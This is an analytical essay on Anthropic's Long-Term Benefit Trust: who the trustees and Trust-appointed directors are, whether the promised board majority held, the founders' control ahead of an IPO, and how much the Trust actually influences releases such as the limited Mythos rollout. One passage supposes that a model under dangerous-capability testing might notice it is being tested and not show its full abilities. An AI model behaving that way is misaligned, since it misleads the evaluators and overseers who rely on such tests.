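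This is a reasonable answer to the worry about investors. A fund that wants faster releases can no longer gather votes to replace the founders' three directors, and a hostile bidder cannot buy control on the stock market. Anthropic has long warned about powerful AI falling into authoritarian hands, so it has a reason beyond protecting its managers to make itself hard to buy. The founders also have a five-year record of running the company, while nobody knows who its largest public stockholders will be five years from now.

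But it also requires the public to trust the people the commitment was supposed to bind. Unlike the trustees, the founders have a large financial stake. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but at the offer price, the remaining 20% of 240 million shares is worth about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the financial motive but not others a founder might have, such as wanting to beat OpenAI or being sure that they judge a model better than the trustees do.

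The Trust constrains the founders on some large decisions. If the founders wanted to drop the public benefit purpose, they could win the stockholder vote alone, assuming an ordinary majority is enough, but their three directors could not pass the board resolution without at least one director elected by the Trust. They would also need such a director's support to sell the company, and they can block a sale themselves. Because neither side can easily make these decisions without the other, this arrangement gives much better protection than the public benefit form does by itself.

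Stopping a dangerous release is harder. Management can normally go ahead unless the board intervenes, and the founders who run Anthropic know more about its models than part-time trustees do. The Trust needs all four of its directors to overrule the founders, so the founders prevail if even one of the four agrees with them. That director may sincerely think that the evidence of danger is weak, or that a delay would give the lead to a less careful company, which is close to Anthropic's own reason for existing.

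Employees could be the deciding check if the dispute depends on the seventh seat. They understand the technology, and many joined because of the mission, but they also work for the founders. A secret ballot with full access to the safety evidence would be a much stronger safeguard than a quick vote organized by the managers whose decision is in dispute.

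## What the Trust has done with its powers

Choosing directors is the Trust's main power, and since 2023 it has used that power four times at most.

| Date | Event | Trust's directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Trust appoints Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent | 1 |
| May 2025 | The Trust appoints Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | 2 |
| February 13, 2026 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joins the board | 3, if the Trust appointed him |
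| April 14, 2026 | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, head of the drugmaker Novartis | 4 of 7, by Anthropic's count |
| May 22, 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 of 6, with one seat empty |

The Trust was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce Kreps's appointment until May 2024, in a statement that Stein-Perlman quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

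It is harder to tell whether the later appointments were on time. The 2023 schedule gave no dates or sums for those seats, only a four-year deadline for a majority, which the Trust met more than a year early. The Trust may still have been late by the fundraising milestones. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so the company had probably passed any milestone it set in 2023 long before Narasimhan joined.

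### Whether Anthropic kept the promise of a majority

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked in a 2026 forum comment whether the Trust elects a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised, and answered "Kinda."

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". It named all seven directors but didn't say which four it counted as Trust-appointed. Three of them are Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. Kingston first thought the fourth was Liddell, although the announcement of Liddell's appointment hadn't mentioned the Trust, as those for Kreps and Hastings had. After a suggestion from Stein-Perlman, he thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. loops chose Liddell by elimination, but that assumes stockholders elected both Amodeis, which is the point in dispute.

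Whether the Trust's fourth appointee was Liddell or Daniela Amodei matters because Liddell is an outsider and Amodei helps run the company. If it was Amodei, the Trust had put only three outsiders on a board of seven, and the Trust's majority depended on a co-founder.

Either way, the Trust's directors were a majority of the sitting board for 38 days. Kreps stepped down on May 22, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. By that measure, Anthropic kept its promise despite the vacancy.

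The trustees left a board seat empty for at least five months, though filling it would have restored their majority. While it was empty, Anthropic adopted its September charter, drew up the founders' 50.1% share and filed to go public. The Trust therefore had only three of the six sitting directors during the largest change in control of the company since 2023. The delay may have been innocent, since finding the first trustees took a year and a good candidate might not want to join a board just before a listing. Still, it is the best public evidence that the trustees do not guard their power closely.

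### Who the trustees are now

Shah, the chair, is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. Matheny and Christiano, the two with the strongest backgrounds in AI risk, had left by the start of 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls Anthropic's main rival. Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026.

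Several of the original trustees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took AI risk seriously early on. Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Shah was a managing director of GiveWell, which rates charities. The newer trustees come mostly from government and academia:

- Richard Fontaine, who joined in 2025, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department.
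- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 and left in August.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and later won a Nobel prize in economics.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, is a Harvard physicist known for work showing that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

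One of the Trust's five seats was still vacant in late October 2026, and the Trust had not been full at any point that year.

Kingston worried about the loss of technical knowledge. Writing before Stubbs joined, he thought the trustees could cover foreign policy and economic disruption but were weaker on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He noted in Bernanke's favor that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everybody. The same concern applies to the directors. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior jobs at large companies, but none made a career in AI safety.

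Suppose the trustees receive a report that a new model failed to help test subjects build a weapon. An alignment researcher would ask whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the model had noticed it was being tested. Bernanke could ask those questions too, but someone would probably have to suggest them. Stubbs would help here, because he has led large scientific projects and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. He should be good at spotting a weak experiment even outside his own field.

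The opposite view is that the new trustees are more independent and harder to ignore. The first trustees shared many of the founders' worries about AI, which made them likely to care about safety but perhaps less likely to doubt the founders' judgment. Bernanke made his reputation long before Anthropic existed, and his resignation in protest would be front-page news. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him "a heavyweight for a governance structure critics still question". Narasimhan's experience is also somewhat relevant to safety, since he has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines in an industry where regulators can refuse to let a product be sold.

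Both views are partly right, because a trustee has to recognize a danger before a threat to resign can help. The Trust could hire technical advisers who report only to the trustees, which would be easier than finding one person with Christiano's knowledge and Bernanke's standing. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

Cuéllar's departure is more troubling for the Trust's independence. Kahn reports that after about seven months as a trustee, he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The rule against trustees having a financial stake in the company didn't prevent this. There is no sign that he went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee, but later trustees now know that such jobs are possible and may be tempted to do so. A ban on working for the company for two or three years after leaving the Trust would remove that temptation.

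The other links between trustees and the company are weaker. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs had helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to Claude and other models. That is ordinary work for a university adviser. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, he mentioned conversations with both Amodeis, which is unsurprising because trustees consult the company before choosing a new trustee.

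Trustees are paid only for their time and service, according to Quartz (2026). When Anthropic announced Fontaine and Cuéllar as trustees, it did not say how much they would be paid or how often the trustees meet, both of which would help show how much work they do. Four meetings a year would make the Trust an advisory panel, while weekly calls with the safety staff would let the trustees notice problems management hadn't raised.

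### Influence short of a vote

Trustees may affect Anthropic's decisions without removing anybody. The evidence for this comes from documents, named people and the press, roughly in order from strongest to weakest.

The charter gives the Trust advance notice of major actions. The Responsible Scaling Policy has also provided that the board would consult the trustees before changing the policy, and that they would receive management's reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release. This access is useful because the trustees can object before a decision is made.

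But neither document lets them stop a release. An agreement with California's attorney general, which Stokel-Walker describes, explicitly lets OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't make clear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule leaving the decision to the board.

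The policy's 2026 revision shows that a right to be consulted may be worth little. In February, Anthropic replaced its promise to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with nonbinding plans. Stopping could hand the lead to less careful rivals, which is a serious argument for the change. Mowshowitz takes the registration statement to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Still, the old promise was one of the few that would have cost Anthropic a great deal of money to keep.

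The trustees said nothing in public about the revision, which loosened Anthropic's most important safety promise. They may have agreed with it, or objected and lost. At the time they had appointed two or three of the six directors, too few to outvote the rest even if they voted together. About seven weeks later, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors held a majority.

When Bahl left the Trust, she said that she was impressed by how seriously Anthropic's leaders approached safety. Robinson said that their commitment had endured as the company grew. Neither had equity in Anthropic, and both would probably have offered less praise if management had ignored them. But people rarely complain in a company's own announcement of their departure, and neither mentioned a decision that the Trust had changed.

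The Mythos episode comes closer to a concrete example. In April 2026 Anthropic released its new Mythos model only to a small group of organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might help people carry out cyberattacks unless software makers could first test their products against it. The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release, but this is a second-hand press account of private conversations, so it deserves less weight than a policy document or a trustee's on-the-record statement.

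Even if the account is accurate, "encouraged" could mean two things. The trustees may have persuaded a management that wanted a wide release to limit it, which is the kind of influence the Trust's designers hoped for. Or management may have already decided on a limited release, and the trustees endorsed that decision. Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful, since a wave of attacks carried out with its model would also have been a disaster for the business. The restriction was also fairly short. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Two months may have been long enough to fix the worst flaws, but it is little evidence of whether the trustees could get the company to accept a delay of a year.

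### What the lack of conflict can show

The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked something that management wanted. The trustees may settle disagreements early and in private, as a good board does, or they may be afraid to disagree. Or management may not yet have proposed anything they thought bad enough to fight over.

Three years without a public clash with management provide little evidence about which of these explanations is right. Suppose that an effective Trust would clash publicly with management once every 20 years on average, and a timid one never would. The effective Trust would still have about an 86% chance of going three years without a clash. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance that the Trust is effective at about 46%, down from 50%. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because for almost all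 of that time the Trust's directors were too few to outvote the others.

Removing a director who had voted for a risky release would settle much of the question, as would a trustee resigning and explaining why. But if the trustees can influence the company quietly, such events will be rare. To detect that influence, outsiders would need to know what management wanted before it spoke to the trustees, what the trustees advised, and what the company then did. The trustees' influence would be clear if management had planned to release a model in March but, after they objected, delayed it until September and lost significant revenue. If management had instead gone ahead despite five separate objections and no director had lost their seat, that would be good evidence that the Trust was unwilling to use its powers.

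*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors check whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. That is the right time to look, because holding back a model would hurt the company most then. But a delay alone wouldn't show that the Trust had caused it, since the founders might have wanted one anyway.

Anthropic could publish the trustees' advice after a delay, which would let outsiders check this without exposing current secrets. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, including those that Bernanke chaired. AI moves so fast that a five-year delay would be too long to be much use, but one year might be enough to protect most commercial plans.

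The appointment to Kreps's old seat will provide evidence sooner. If the trustees choose someone who has publicly opposed one of Anthropic's releases and knows enough to argue with its safety staff, it would be hard to explain the choice as only an attempt to avoid trouble. Choosing another respected chief executive would be consistent with both explanations.
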